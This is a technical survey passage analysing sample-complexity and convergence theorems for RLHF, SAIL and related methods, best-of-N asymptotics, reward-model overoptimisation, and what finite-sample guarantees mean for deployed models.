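The samples in this theorem are queries to a simulator, not human comparisons. The rewards are known, and the algorithm uses the queries to learn how likely each action is to lead to each next state. In text generation these probabilities are already known, so an algorithm would learn almost nothing from such a simulator. The theorem is useful for alignment because it shows why regularisation changes the rate, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many human comparisons a developer should collect.

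The lower bound uses a choice between two actions whose values differ by D, with too little data to tell which is better. For any policy, the regularised losses in the two possible cases add up to at least

2β·log cosh(D/(2β)).

When D is much smaller than β, the unavoidable loss is about D²/(4β), so halving the uncertainty divides the loss by four. When D is much larger than β, the loss is close to D, so halving the uncertainty only halves it. The same formula gives both rates and the change between them, which occurs when ε is about as large as β.

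In simulations of a small problem built from this choice, with 100 to 30 million samples per state–action pair, the average loss stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the theoretical rate. Liu also derives the exact constant in the fast rate as the number of samples tends to infinity. On seven small problems with a million samples per pair, the measured loss was within 2.1% of the asymptotic prediction. The asymptotic theorem gives the more accurate estimate here because the finite-sample theorem must also cover the worst problem and leaves its constant unspecified.

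### The regularised optimum and the highest reward

The fast rate applies to the gap from the policy that maximises J, which can have a much lower expected reward than the policy that always gives the best response. If the best response has reference probability q, the difference in expected reward can be as large as β·log(1/q), but is often smaller. Suppose two responses have rewards of 0 and 0.1, the reference policy gives the better one with probability 0.1, and β is 0.1. The regularised optimum gives the better response only 23% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.023, which is 0.077 below the maximum. A guarantee that the gap in J is at most 0.01 does not reduce this difference.

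Developers could lower β until the two optima nearly coincide, but they would lose the advantage in the number of samples. Liu points out that approximating the highest unregularised reward to within ε requires β to be at most about ε divided by factors for the horizon and the number of actions. Since max{ε, β} is then ε, the required number of samples returns to the order of 1/ε².

Raising β has the opposite effect. For a one-step problem with rewards between 0 and 1, the reference policy's gap is at most 1/(8β), so with β = 12.5 the reference policy is 0.01-optimal without any human comparisons.

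## What must be assumed to prove that training reaches the best policy?

When training follows gradients instead of finding exact maxima, a proof that it reaches the best policy must rule out poor stationary points. Proofs often do this by assuming the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which every stationary point is a global optimum. In the bilevel formulation of RLHF, most theorems assume this condition only for the inner objective, which trains the policy, and not for the outer objective, which fits the reward model. They therefore show that inner training finds the best policy for a given reward model, but for the whole procedure they bound only the size of a gradient, so it could still end near a poor stationary point.

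### The PL condition at the inner and outer levels

The PARL guarantee of Chakraborty and colleagues is of this kind. Its 1/T rate counts updates of the reward model, not human comparisons.

Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, provide a sample count and avoid second derivatives. They use the penalised objective of Shen and colleagues, in which f is the outer loss, V(θ; r_ν) is the value of policy θ under a reward model with parameters ν, and λ weights the policy's optimality gap. Let θ★ be the best policy for r_ν, θ_λ the policy that minimises the penalised objective, and Φ(ν) that minimum. The gradient is

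∇Φ(ν) = ∇_ν f(ν,θ_λ) + λ·[∇_ν V(θ★; r_ν) − ∇_ν V(θ_λ; r_ν)].

Every update of the reward model therefore requires two trained policies, θ★ and θ_λ. The algorithm finds each by gradient steps, and the PL condition ensures that enough steps bring both close to optimal. Without this condition, a policy could stop improving too early, and the formula would give the wrong direction for the reward model. The penalty weight λ also multiplies any error in the bracket, so with λ = 100, an error of 0.001 there becomes an error of 0.1 in the gradient.

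Gaur and colleagues obtain a bound of about ε^(−1) reward-model updates and ε^(−3) samples, or about ε^(−2) samples per update. The result covers continuous states and actions, and it allows for the biased gradient estimates that arise because the algorithm approximates future rewards and cuts trajectories short. But they do not assume a PL condition for the outer objective, so Wu and colleagues, in their paper on SAIL, classify the guarantee as local. Wu and colleagues also list a rate of ε^(−3) for PARL and the original SAIL, but they take this figure from the general analysis by Gaur and colleagues. The comparison in Gaur and colleagues' own paper includes an iteration count for PARL but no sample complexity.

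Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024) made a much stronger claim in an earlier preprint, *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*. They said that about ε^(−7/2) samples were enough for global optimality with neural networks. They assumed that the reward-learning loss, which is the outer objective, satisfies weak gradient domination. In its usual form, this condition bounds the value gap by a multiple of the gradient's length, whereas the PL condition uses the squared length. Under this assumption, a small gradient implies a small value gap, so the result would depend on whether neural networks satisfy the condition. The researchers reportedly withdrew the preprint in May 2025, so its rate should not count as an established result.

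### Unrestricted distributions and neural policies

A theorem can do without the PL condition if training can set every response probability freely. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, study this case and the case of neural policies side by side. Their problem is to maximise a reward R for helpfulness while keeping the expected value of a safety score R_s at or above zero. With one safety constraint, it becomes a game between the policy and a weight w on safety:

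minimise over w ≥ 0 the maximum over π of E[R(x,y) + w·R_s(x,y)] − β·E[KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

The weight rises when the policy violates the constraint and falls when the policy is safer than required. Ordinary gradient steps can make the policy and the weight circle the solution. For example, if the objective is the product of two numbers, one chosen to raise it and the other to lower it, each simultaneous step of size α multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of about 145 over 1,000 steps.

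The optimistic method first predicts the next policy and weight, and then updates each one using the prediction for the other. For unrestricted distributions, Li and colleagues prove that

E[KL(π★ ‖ π_t)] + (w★ − w_t)² ≤ C·ρ^(t−1), with ρ < 1.

The theorem gives a last-iterate bound. It assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint by a positive margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least p_min > 0. Since p_min cannot exceed 1 divided by the number of possible responses, it is extremely small for text.

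The proof uses the fact that the objective is concave in the response probabilities, but that does not make it concave in a neural network's parameters. Suppose the objective is the probability p = σ(θ) of a good response. At θ = −4 and θ = 0, p is 0.018 and 0.5, which average 0.259. At the midpoint, θ = −2, p is only 0.119, below that average, so the objective is not concave in θ even though it is linear in p. A network may also be unable to represent the average of two of its own policies.

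For neural policies, Li and colleagues replace the exact updates with natural-gradient steps. This adds an error term to their bound that approaches 2g/(1 − ρ) as training continues, where g depends on p_min and on how accurately the algorithm computes each step. With ρ = 0.99 and g = 0.001, the term approaches 0.2, so longer training does not remove it.

The paper measures the error g of a step against the exact natural-gradient step, so g would be zero if the gradients were perfect. But a natural-gradient step is zero wherever the ordinary gradient is zero, so if a network's objective has a poor local maximum, perfect gradients will not move the policy away from it. The guarantee is therefore convincing only where steps in the parameters closely follow the exact updates over all distributions. The two coincide when every response has its own logit, as Li and colleagues note.

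In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the step sizes were deliberately set large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version satisfied the safety constraint and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety. The experiment used PPO-style updates, so it supports the idea of damping oscillations but doesn't test the bound.

| Result | What the theorem bounds | Condition that replaces exact optimisation | Rate |
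|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues (PARL) | Gradient of the outer objective | PL condition and stronger curvature, inner level | 1/T over reward-model updates |
| Gaur and colleagues (2025) | Gradient of the outer objective | PL condition, inner level | ε^(−3) samples |
| Gaur and colleagues (2024, reportedly withdrawn) | Value gap (claimed) | Weak gradient domination, outer level | ε^(−7/2) samples (claimed) |
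| Li and colleagues, unrestricted distributions | Distance from the best policy | Concavity in the probabilities | C·ρ^(t−1) |
| Li and colleagues, neural policies | Distance from the best policy, plus a lasting error | Nearly exact updates | C·ρ^(t−1) plus the error |
| Wu and colleagues (SAIL) | Value gap of a penalised objective | PL condition derived for log-linear policies | ε^(−1)·log(1/ε) samples |

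Some of these results use ε to bound a squared gradient and others use it to bound a value gap, so a smaller power of 1/ε doesn't necessarily mean a better algorithm.

### The objective in the SAIL theorem

The theorem of Wu and colleagues comes closest to a finite-sample global guarantee for online alignment. SAIL avoids the nested problem by treating β·log(π_θ(y|x)/π_θ₀(y|x)) as the reward of a response, as DPO does, where θ₀ are the parameters of the supervised fine-tuned model. For pairs of responses drawn from the current policy, it maximises

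S(θ) = E[log σ(β·log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ₀(y_w|x)) − β·log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_θ₀(y_l|x)))],

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Because this implied reward changes with the policy, the performance difference lemma does not apply. Wu and colleagues therefore study the curvature of S directly, under two structural assumptions.

The first assumption is that the policy is log-linear. Each response has a fixed feature vector ψ(x,y) of length at most 1, its probability is proportional to exp(θᵀψ(x,y)), and θ stays within distance B of θ₀. When SAIL compares two responses to the same prompt, the normalising constants cancel, leaving β·(θ − θ₀)ᵀz inside the sigmoid, where z is the difference between the two feature vectors.

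The other assumption concerns the Fisher matrix C(θ), which for a log-linear policy is the covariance matrix of the features, averaged over prompts. All its eigenvalues must be at least a constant μ_F > 0, so that moving θ in any direction changes the policy. Since the features have length at most 1, the eigenvalues add up to at most 1. With d parameters, μ_F is therefore at most 1/d, or one millionth for a layer with a million parameters.

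A small example shows what the objective favours. Suppose there are two responses with features 1 and 0, people always prefer the one with feature 1, and the policy gives it with probability p, starting from p = 0.1. Two sampled responses differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If they are the same, the comparison contributes log σ(0) = −log 2. Writing u = θ − θ₀,

S(θ) = −log 2 + 2p(1 − p)·[log σ(βu) + log 2].

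The objective S starts at −log 2 and returns towards that value as p approaches 1, because almost every comparison is then between two identical responses and carries no information. With β = 0.1, S is highest at p ≈ 0.66, so the globally best policy for this objective gives the worse response about a third of the time, even though people never prefer it. Identical pairs are rarer in real text, but the theorem's assumptions allow this case.

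This example, like the checks that follow, is a calculation from the printed formulas and does not appear in the paper.

### The curvature argument

To prove strong concavity, Wu and colleagues need a positive lower bound on −∇²S, the matrix that measures how sharply S curves downwards. Let f = log σ(β(θ − θ₀)ᵀz), which is always negative. Let s and H be the gradient and Hessian of log[π_θ(y_w|x)·π_θ(y_l|x)]. Then

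−∇²S = E[−f·ssᵀ − (s∇fᵀ + ∇f sᵀ) − f·H − ∇²f].

An identity connects the pieces: E[ssᵀ] = −E[H] = 2C(θ). It holds because, for any pair of responses, the probabilities that one or the other wins add up to 1. Since z has length at most 2, the number inside the sigmoid lies between −a and a, where a = 2βB. This gives three bounds:

1. E[−f·ssᵀ] is at least log(1 + e^(−a))·2C(θ).
2. E[−f·H] is at least −log(1 + e^a)·2C(θ), because H is negative.
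3. The remaining terms together are at least −e^a·2C(θ).

The coefficients of 2C(θ) add up to −a − e^a, which is negative for every a ≥ 0. The argument therefore does not establish strong concavity anywhere. The paper reaches a different conclusion because its appendix loses a minus sign when it rewrites the bound for f·H. The sum then becomes

log(1 + e^(−a)) + log(1 + e^a) − e^a,

which is positive as long as βB is below about 0.174. This is the source of the local region in which the paper says that SAIL satisfies the PL condition without any extra penalty.

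The two-response example shows that the claim itself is false. With β = 0.1, the published region allows θ to move up to about 1.74 from its starting value. At about 1.1 from the start, where p is roughly 0.035, the gradient of S is zero and S is at its minimum. Under the PL condition, every point in the region with zero gradient would be a global maximum. Both structural assumptions hold in the example, so the failure comes from the lost sign. The curvature is already wrong at the start of training, where S curves upwards for any β below 3.2.

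### The reverse-KL penalty

Wu and colleagues add a second penalty to the objective:

S_γ(θ) = S(θ) − γ·E[KL(π_ref(·|x) ‖ π_θ(·|x))].

The penalty is called reverse-KL because it swaps the two policies in the usual KL penalty. For log-linear policies, the Hessian of this divergence is exactly C(θ), so the penalty adds γ·C(θ) to −∇²S. The earlier bounds are also multiples of C(θ), so a large enough γ outweighs them and makes S_γ strongly concave on the whole set. This central idea still holds after the correction, but the penalty must be larger.

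The published threshold is

γ > 4e^a − 4·log(2 + e^a + e^(−a)).

Restoring the minus sign changes the right-hand side to 4e^a + 4a. The Hessian in the appendix also includes the same factor of 2 twice. Removing the duplicate halves this threshold to 2e^a + 2a, which is at least 2 however small β and B are.

In the two-response example, let β = 0.1 and B = 3, so that the set includes the maximum of S. If the reference policy is the starting policy, the best policy for S_γ depends on γ as follows:

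| Penalty γ | Reason for choosing this value | How often the best policy gives the preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original SAIL objective | 66% |
| 0.1 | Largest value in the last-layer experiments | 40% |
| 0.16 | Enough for concavity in this example, by direct calculation | 29% |
| 1.39 | Published threshold | 10.7% |
| 4.84 | Corrected threshold | 10.2% |

The starting policy already gives the preferred response 10% of the time. A penalty strong enough for the corrected proof therefore prevents over 99% of the possible improvement in S. The direct calculation shows that the penalty doesn't need to be anywhere near the general threshold here, and a sharper proof might allow a much weaker one.

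Wu and colleagues do bound the bias that the penalty causes. If θ★ maximises S and θ_γ maximises S_γ, they prove that

S(θ★) − S(θ_γ) ≤ L_S·G²·γ²/(2μ_γ²),

provided that θ★ lies inside the set and not on its boundary. L_S limits how fast the gradient of S changes, G limits the gradient of the penalty, and μ_γ is the curvature guaranteed for S_γ. The bound looks as if it vanishes with γ², but γ cannot go to zero without making S_γ lose its guaranteed concavity. If γ₀ is the corrected threshold, μ_γ is (γ − γ₀)·μ_F, so γ/μ_γ is always greater than 1/μ_F. With L_S = 1, G = 0.1 and μ_F = 0.01, the bound exceeds 50 for every allowed γ. The actual loss can never be more than log 2, or about 0.69, when the reference policy is the starting policy.

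### From concavity to a sample count

For the convergence rate, Wu and colleagues also assume that the gradient of S_γ changes at a rate of at most L and that the sampled gradients are unbiased with variance at most v. If the objective is μ-strongly concave and each step of size η uses m samples, then

E‖θ_{t+1} − θ_γ‖² ≤ q·E‖θ_t − θ_γ‖² + η²v/m, where q = 1 − 2ημ + η²L².

The proof uses two inequalities to turn distances into value gaps. The gap is at most L/2 times the squared distance, and the squared distance is at most 2/μ times the gap. The appendix applies both inequalities at every step, so the published bound multiplies the gap by (L/μ)·q each time.

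The bound shrinks only if this factor is below 1. Let κ = L/μ. The best step size is η = μ/L², which makes q = 1 − 1/κ² and the whole factor κ − 1/κ. This is below 1 only if κ² − κ − 1 < 0, or κ < (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. With κ = 10, the bound grows by a factor of 9.9 at each step. The theorem as printed therefore applies only if the largest curvature anywhere in the set is less than about 1.62 times the guaranteed minimum curvature.

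The paper derives an explicit value for L,

L = 40·log(1 + e^a) + 32β + 2β² + γ,

which is always above 27. Wu and colleagues say that this is too large for a meaningful rate, so they simply assume a sufficiently small L instead. That assumption carries much of the weight. Nothing in the log-linear or Fisher assumptions makes the curvature nearly equal in all directions.

The order of the result can be rescued by converting between distance and value only once, after the last step:

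E[gap after T steps] ≤ κ·q^T·(initial gap) + v/(2L·m), for η = μ/L².

This shrinks for any κ, as long as the best parameters are not on the boundary of the set, a condition that the paper's own conversion also requires. The number of steps then grows like κ²·log(1/ε) and the number of samples per step like 1/ε, so the total number of samples is again of order ε^(−1)·log(1/ε) for a fixed κ. Ignoring the noise, reducing the gap a hundredfold takes about 690 steps with κ = 10 and about 11.5 million with κ = 1,000.

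The paper's stationary-point theorem for general differentiable policies does not depend on the curvature argument. With no reverse-KL penalty and a step size of at most 1/(2L), the average squared gradient, adjusted for the boundary of the set, is at most

8·log 2/(ηT) + 6v/m.

Every constant is explicit. With η = 0.5 and v = 1, the paper's choices bring the bound down to 0.01 in about 2,200 steps of 1,200 samples each, or 2.7 million samples in total. The theorem still requires smoothness and unbiased gradients.

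### Experiments with only the last layer

Wu and colleagues tested the reverse-KL penalty on three language models. They trained only the final layer, which they describe as the closest practical counterpart to their theory. They used UltraFeedback, a data set of preferences between responses to general instructions. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with the preferred responses in the data.

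| Model | Method | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5B | SAIL | 1% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen, 0.5B | SAIL with γ = 0.1 | 3% | 83% | 14% |
| Phi-3, 3.8B | SAIL | 16% | 40% | 44% |
| Phi-3, 3.8B | SAIL with γ = 0.1 | 23% | 43% | 34% |
| LLaMA-3, 8B | SAIL | 5% | 69% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3, 8B | SAIL with γ = 0.1 | 13% | 59% | 28% |

The penalty raised the win rate of all three models. For LLaMA-3, wins rose from 5% to 13%, but the trained model still lost 59% of the comparisons. For Phi-3, wins and losses both rose because there were fewer ties. The paper's table gives no margins of error, so small differences may be due to chance.

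These results suggest that a modest penalty can help in practice, but they don't confirm the global guarantee. The largest γ in the experiments was 0.1, well below the corrected threshold of at least 2. That threshold is sufficient but not necessary, so the objective may still have been well behaved, though the corrected theorem doesn't prove it.

Training a complete final layer also differs from the theory in two ways. First, adding the same vector to every token's output weights leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue and μ_F cannot be positive. Second, a response contains many tokens, each with its own softmax. After the first token, the normalising constants depend on the text written so far, so they no longer cancel when SAIL compares two responses. Removing the redundant directions could solve the first problem, but the second changes the formula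 for S.

### The best policy in a weak class

Even a fully correct global theorem compares the trained policy only with others in the same class. The loss relative to the best possible policy splits into two parts:

J(best of all) − J(π) = [J(best of all) − J(best in class)] + [J(best in class) − J(π)].

A convergence theorem bounds the second bracketed term. The first depends on what the class can represent, so more training steps or comparisons cannot reduce it.

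Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the frozen layers of a model give A and C the same features. A log-linear policy must then give A and C equal probability, whatever its parameters are. Without a KL penalty, the best such policy almost always gives B, because A and C have an average reward of only 0.5. Training can converge towards an expected reward of 0.6, but a policy that could distinguish A from C could approach 1. Training only the last layer makes the objective easier to analyse because the features stay fixed, but this also prevents the model from learning such distinctions.

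Wu and colleagues also trained the same models with LoRA, which adds small adjustable matrices to a network's layers. With LoRA and the reverse-KL penalty, LLaMA-3 won 34% of its comparisons on UltraFeedback and lost 37%, while the best last-layer version won 13% and lost 59%. The gap is consistent with training only the last layer being too restrictive, though the two setups may differ in other ways. The LoRA policies are not log-linear, so the theorem's global guarantee does not cover the models that performed better.

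## What do limit theorems say about picking the best of several answers?

Best-of-N sampling can also improve a model's answers without training it. The reference policy draws N responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Because there are no training steps, limit theorems about this method describe what happens as the number of draws, the length of the responses, or both increase. As responses grow longer, best-of-N can approach the policy that KL-regularised training aims for. But if the reward model makes errors, drawing ever more responses can make the answers worse.

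### Distance from the reference policy

Best-of-N is itself a policy, π_N. To compute its probabilities, we can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one per response, arranged from lowest to highest score, with each slice as wide as that response's reference probability. Drawing a response is then equivalent to picking a uniform random number and finding the slice that contains it. The best of N responses is the one whose slice contains the largest of N such numbers, so a response whose slice runs from a to b is chosen with probability b^N − a^N. In the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for the better response B, the best of 16 draws is B with probability 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%.

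The same picture gives a bound on how far best-of-N moves from the reference policy:

1. The largest of N uniform numbers has density N·u^(N−1), while a single number has density 1.
2. The KL divergence between the two is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)), which is log N + (N − 1)·E[log u].
3. Under the first density, E[log u] = −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.
4. Looking up the slice discards the exact value of u, and discarding information never increases a KL divergence. Therefore

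KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 16, the bound is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The bound holds for every N, prompt and reward model, and has no unspecified constant.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression, which researchers had long used as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers. Best-of-N can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

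| N | Upper bound on KL | True KL, two equally likely answers | True KL, better answer has probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 1.42 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

The bound becomes loose once N is large enough that the top-scoring response is likely to appear several times. If that response has reference probability q, the amount by which the bound exceeds the true value eventually grows at least as fast as log(N·q). The bound is nearly exact when repeats are rare. If no response has a reference probability above p, the excess is at most 2N(N − 1)·p, which is less than 0.0005 for N = 16 and p = 10^(−6). Repeats are usually rare for long, open-ended answers, but often not for short factual ones. In tests with Gemma 9B, Beirami and colleagues found the bound clearly too high at N of about 20 for prompts with few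 plausible answers, such as a question about the capital of France.

They also bound the win rate, the chance that the best of N outscores one fresh response from the reference policy, with ties counting half. The win rate is at most N/(N + 1), or 94% for N = 16, because each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best if there are no ties. A win means a higher score from the reward model, so neither bound measures quality as people would judge it.

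### Long responses with independent tokens

One can also state the goal of KL-regularised training as maximising expected reward while keeping the policy's KL divergence from π_ref within a budget. The solution is again the reweighted reference policy, with β chosen so that the KL divergence equals the budget. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) asked why best-of-N often performs about as well as this optimum in experiments, even though it uses no optimisation.

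Their answer relies on a very simple model of text. A response has m tokens, each drawn independently from the same fixed distribution over a finite vocabulary. The reward is a sum of one score per token, and different tokens have different scores. Let b be the KL budget per token, and let the number of draws grow with length as N = exp(m·b). The theorem states that

KL(π_N ‖ π★)/m → 0 as m → ∞,

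where π★ is the KL-constrained optimum with total budget m·b.

When tokens are independent, only their frequencies affect the reward. The chance that a random response of m tokens has frequencies close to some distribution ν is roughly exp(−m·KL(ν ‖ p)), where p is the reference distribution of a single token. Among exp(m·b) responses, frequencies almost certainly appear if their divergence from p is below b, and almost certainly don't if it is above b. Picking the highest-scoring response therefore maximises the reward over all frequencies within the budget b, which is the constrained problem.

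To get from similar rewards to similar policies, the proof uses the earlier identity for a policy's gap in J, divided by β:

KL(π ‖ π★) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[r]/β + log Z,

where Z is the normalising constant of π★. Divide by m and apply this to best-of-N. The first term is at most log(N)/m = b. The second tends to s/β, where s is the highest average reward per token that the budget allows. The third is a constant, log λ. For π★ itself the left side is zero and the budget is fully used, so b − s/β + log λ = 0. The divergence per token from best-of-N to π★ therefore has a limit of at most zero, and it cannot be negative.

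A small example, not from the paper, shows what dividing by m hides. Let each token be B with probability 0.1 and A otherwise, and let the reward be the number of Bs. With b = 0.0444, the constrained optimum raises the probability of B to 0.2, and the three terms above are 0.044 − 0.162 + 0.118 = 0. For a response of 100 tokens, N is about 85. The best of 85 responses has 18 Bs on average, compared with 20 under the optimum, and this count varies much less (a standard deviation of 1.6 instead of 4).

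| Response length | Draws needed, N | KL from best-of-N to the optimum | The same, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 85 | 0.64 | 0.0064 |
| 10,000 tokens | about 10^193 | about 2.8 | about 0.0003 |

The divergence per token tends to zero, as the theorem implies, but the divergence between whole responses grows. The optimum spreads its responses over a range of counts that widens like √m, while best-of-N stays within a few counts of the maximum. Yang and colleagues describe the divergence between the two policies as vanishingly small, but their theorem supports this only for the divergence per token.

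The number of draws is a more practical obstacle. Even at this small budget, a response of 1,000 tokens would need about 2 × 10^19 draws, so developers never reach the regime the theorem describes. The evidence for realistic N comes from simulations. Yang and colleagues randomly generated distributions and found that the total divergence stayed below 0.01 for every N up to 1,000 when there were more than 1,000 possible outcomes, and below 0.5 when there were fewer than 10. The theorem doesn't explain why the divergence stayed this low, since the simulations involve no long sequences.

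### Responses with memory

In real text, each token depends on earlier ones. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that the equivalence still holds when the text is a Markov chain, meaning that the next token depends only on a fixed number of previous tokens. With N = exp(m·b), the divergence per token between best-of-N and the constrained optimum again tends to zero.

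Their proof has the same structure as the earlier one but counts transitions between states instead of single tokens. A state is the recent context. The reward must be a sum of scores r(i,j), one for each move from state i to state j. The optimum reweights the probability of that move, P(i,j), to P(i,j)·exp(r(i,j)/β). The constant λ becomes the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with these reweighted entries, and the same three terms cancel.

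This removes the least realistic assumption, but the remaining ones still exclude much of what developers reward. Local scores can represent a style or a penalty for repetition, but generally not whether a long proof is correct, which depends on how distant steps fit together. The chain must also be able to get from every state to every other and must start from its long-run distribution. Even a context of two tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives 2.5 billion states, so a response would have to be extremely long before its transition frequencies settled down, and the theorem gives no rate that would show how long.

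Balasundaram and Rameshwar also obtain exact results for a single choice (m = 1). Best-of-N multiplies the density at position u by N·u^(N−1), while the optimum multiplies it by a constant times exp(r/β). The two agree exactly only if the reward at position u is a constant plus β·(N − 1)·log u, which is impossible with a finite vocabulary. For d equally likely tokens with rewards of this form, the divergence between the two is about N/(8(N − 2)d²) when N is at least 4. With N = 16 and d = 1,000, that is about 10^(−7). The case of arbitrary finite distributions remains open.

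### More draws with an imperfect reward model

In both equivalence theorems, the reward used to evaluate responses is also the one used to select them. If that reward comes from a fitted model, the theorems show that best-of-N and the constrained optimum both favor responses the model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong.

This example adds a response C to the earlier responses A and B, which have true rewards of 0 and 1 and reference probabilities of just under 0.9 and 0.1. C appears once in a million draws. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model scores it at 1.5. The reward model scores A and B correctly.

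| N | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.9999 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1 million | 1.32 | 0.37 |
| 10 million | 1.50 | 0.00005 |

The score converges to its maximum, as a limit theorem would guarantee, but the true reward converges to zero. The reward model's root-mean-square error on responses from the reference policy is only 0.0015, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem.

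Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound this effect at finite N. Let e be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, R_max the range of the rewards, and C the coverage coefficient of a policy π with which best-of-N has to compete. Once N is at least a constant times C·log(R_max/e), the loss in true reward relative to π is at most of order

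R_max·C·log(R_max/e)/N + e·√N.

The first term reflects the risk that none of the N draws is as good as a response from π. The second comes from reward errors. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of any response by at most N, so its own coverage coefficient is at most N. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument used earlier for the chi-squared penalty then gives an error of at most e·√N.

Ignoring constants, with R_max = 1, C = 10 and e = 0.01, the bound is 0.56 at N = 100, falls to 0.31 at about N = 440, and rises to 1.0 at N = 10,000, where it is useless. The equivalence theorems set N = exp(m·b), which makes the second term grow exponentially with response length.

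Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which the loss is of order e·√N, up to logarithms, so the loss itself can grow with N, which a rising upper bound alone doesn't prove. With the best choice of N, their upper bound on the loss is of order e^(2/3), and they show that for every N there is a problem on which best-of-N does no better than this, up to logarithms. For e = 0.001, e^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times e.

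Best-of-N has a better bound under a stricter form of coverage, which limits the largest value of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), C_max, rather than its average, C. The first term then shrinks to R_max·exp(−N/C_max). With C_max = 10 and e = 0.01, about 46 draws bring the bound down to 0.08. However, C_max can be far larger than C. If π gives one response probability 10^(−4), π_ref gives it 10^(−8), and the two otherwise almost agree, C is about 2 and C_max is 10,000.

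No method that relies on the same reward model can guarantee a loss below the order of e·√C. To reach that level, Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, an algorithm that applies the chi-squared penalty while sampling. It uses a first batch of responses to calculate a threshold λ, then draws again and accepts each response with probability proportional to max{0, r̂ − λ}. The penalty strength β determines the threshold, so N only has to be large enough for the algorithm to accept something. In the example with the overrated response C, β = 0.01 gives a threshold of about 0.9. The algorithm then accepts about one draw in 60 and, even with unlimited draws, returns C with probability only 0.00006.

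The guarantee for this algorithm doesn't weaken as N grows. Its performance can still decline from a good early result, but never below the guaranteed level. The best β depends on e and C, which developers don't know, so they would have to tune β.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on questions with checkable answers, using four reward models of different sizes. On the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the smallest reward model, OASST, produced the predicted pattern. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to Phi-3-Mini, the model that generated the answers, with a budget of 8,192 draws.

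| Reward model (GSM8K) | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM, 2B | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM, 3B | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM, 7B | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the two larger reward models, best-of-N did about as well as InferenceTimePessimism, even at 8,192 draws. Many of the differences across the three test sets were within the margin of error, and the setup gave InferenceTimePessimism an advantage because the researchers tuned β but fixed N. They suspect that right-or-wrong rewards also help best-of-N. With such rewards, the best policy can spread its probability over the correct answers in proportion to their reference probabilities, which makes C and C_max equal. They expect a larger difference between the two methods when graders also judge the reasoning behind an answer, but did not test this.

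## What does a finite-sample guarantee promise about a deployed model?

Most of the finite-sample theorems covered so far end in a statement like this one:

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, J★ − J(π̂) ≤ ε.

The left side is the suboptimality gap of the learned policy π̂, and ε usually shrinks as the data grow. Even if every assumption holds, such a bound guarantees little about the answer a particular user will receive.

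### The clauses of a typical bound

The probability 1 − δ is over the random draw of training data, not over the model's responses. If 1,000 developers each collected their own comparisons and ran the same algorithm with δ = 0.05, the theorem would allow about 50 of them to end up with a gap larger than ε, and none of them could tell from the theorem whether they were among the 50.

The value J is the average reward, usually minus a KL penalty. The reward is whatever best explains the annotators' choices, provided that those choices fit the assumed model. Under Bradley–Terry, the difference in reward between two responses measures how reliably people choose one over the other, not how much the choice matters. If 99.3% of people prefer a correct answer to a misspelt one, and 99.3% prefer it to one with a dangerous drug dose, both bad answers score 5 points below the correct one.

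J also averages over prompts from the training distribution. The comparison policy is only the best in its class, and that class may be weak.

The guarantee applies to the policy π̂ that a particular algorithm outputs, often one that finds exact maxima. Developers instead run a gradient method for a limited time and pick a checkpoint. They may then add a system prompt, change the sampling temperature or compress the weights. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward changes by at most the total variation distance between the old and new policies, which is the largest difference in the probability the two policies give to any set of responses. Small changes to each token can add up to a large distance. If each token has a 0.1% chance of coming out differently, a 500-token response has up to a 39% chance of differing.

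Finally, many theorems hold only "up to a constant". If the constant is 20, a bound of order 0.01 guarantees only 0.2.

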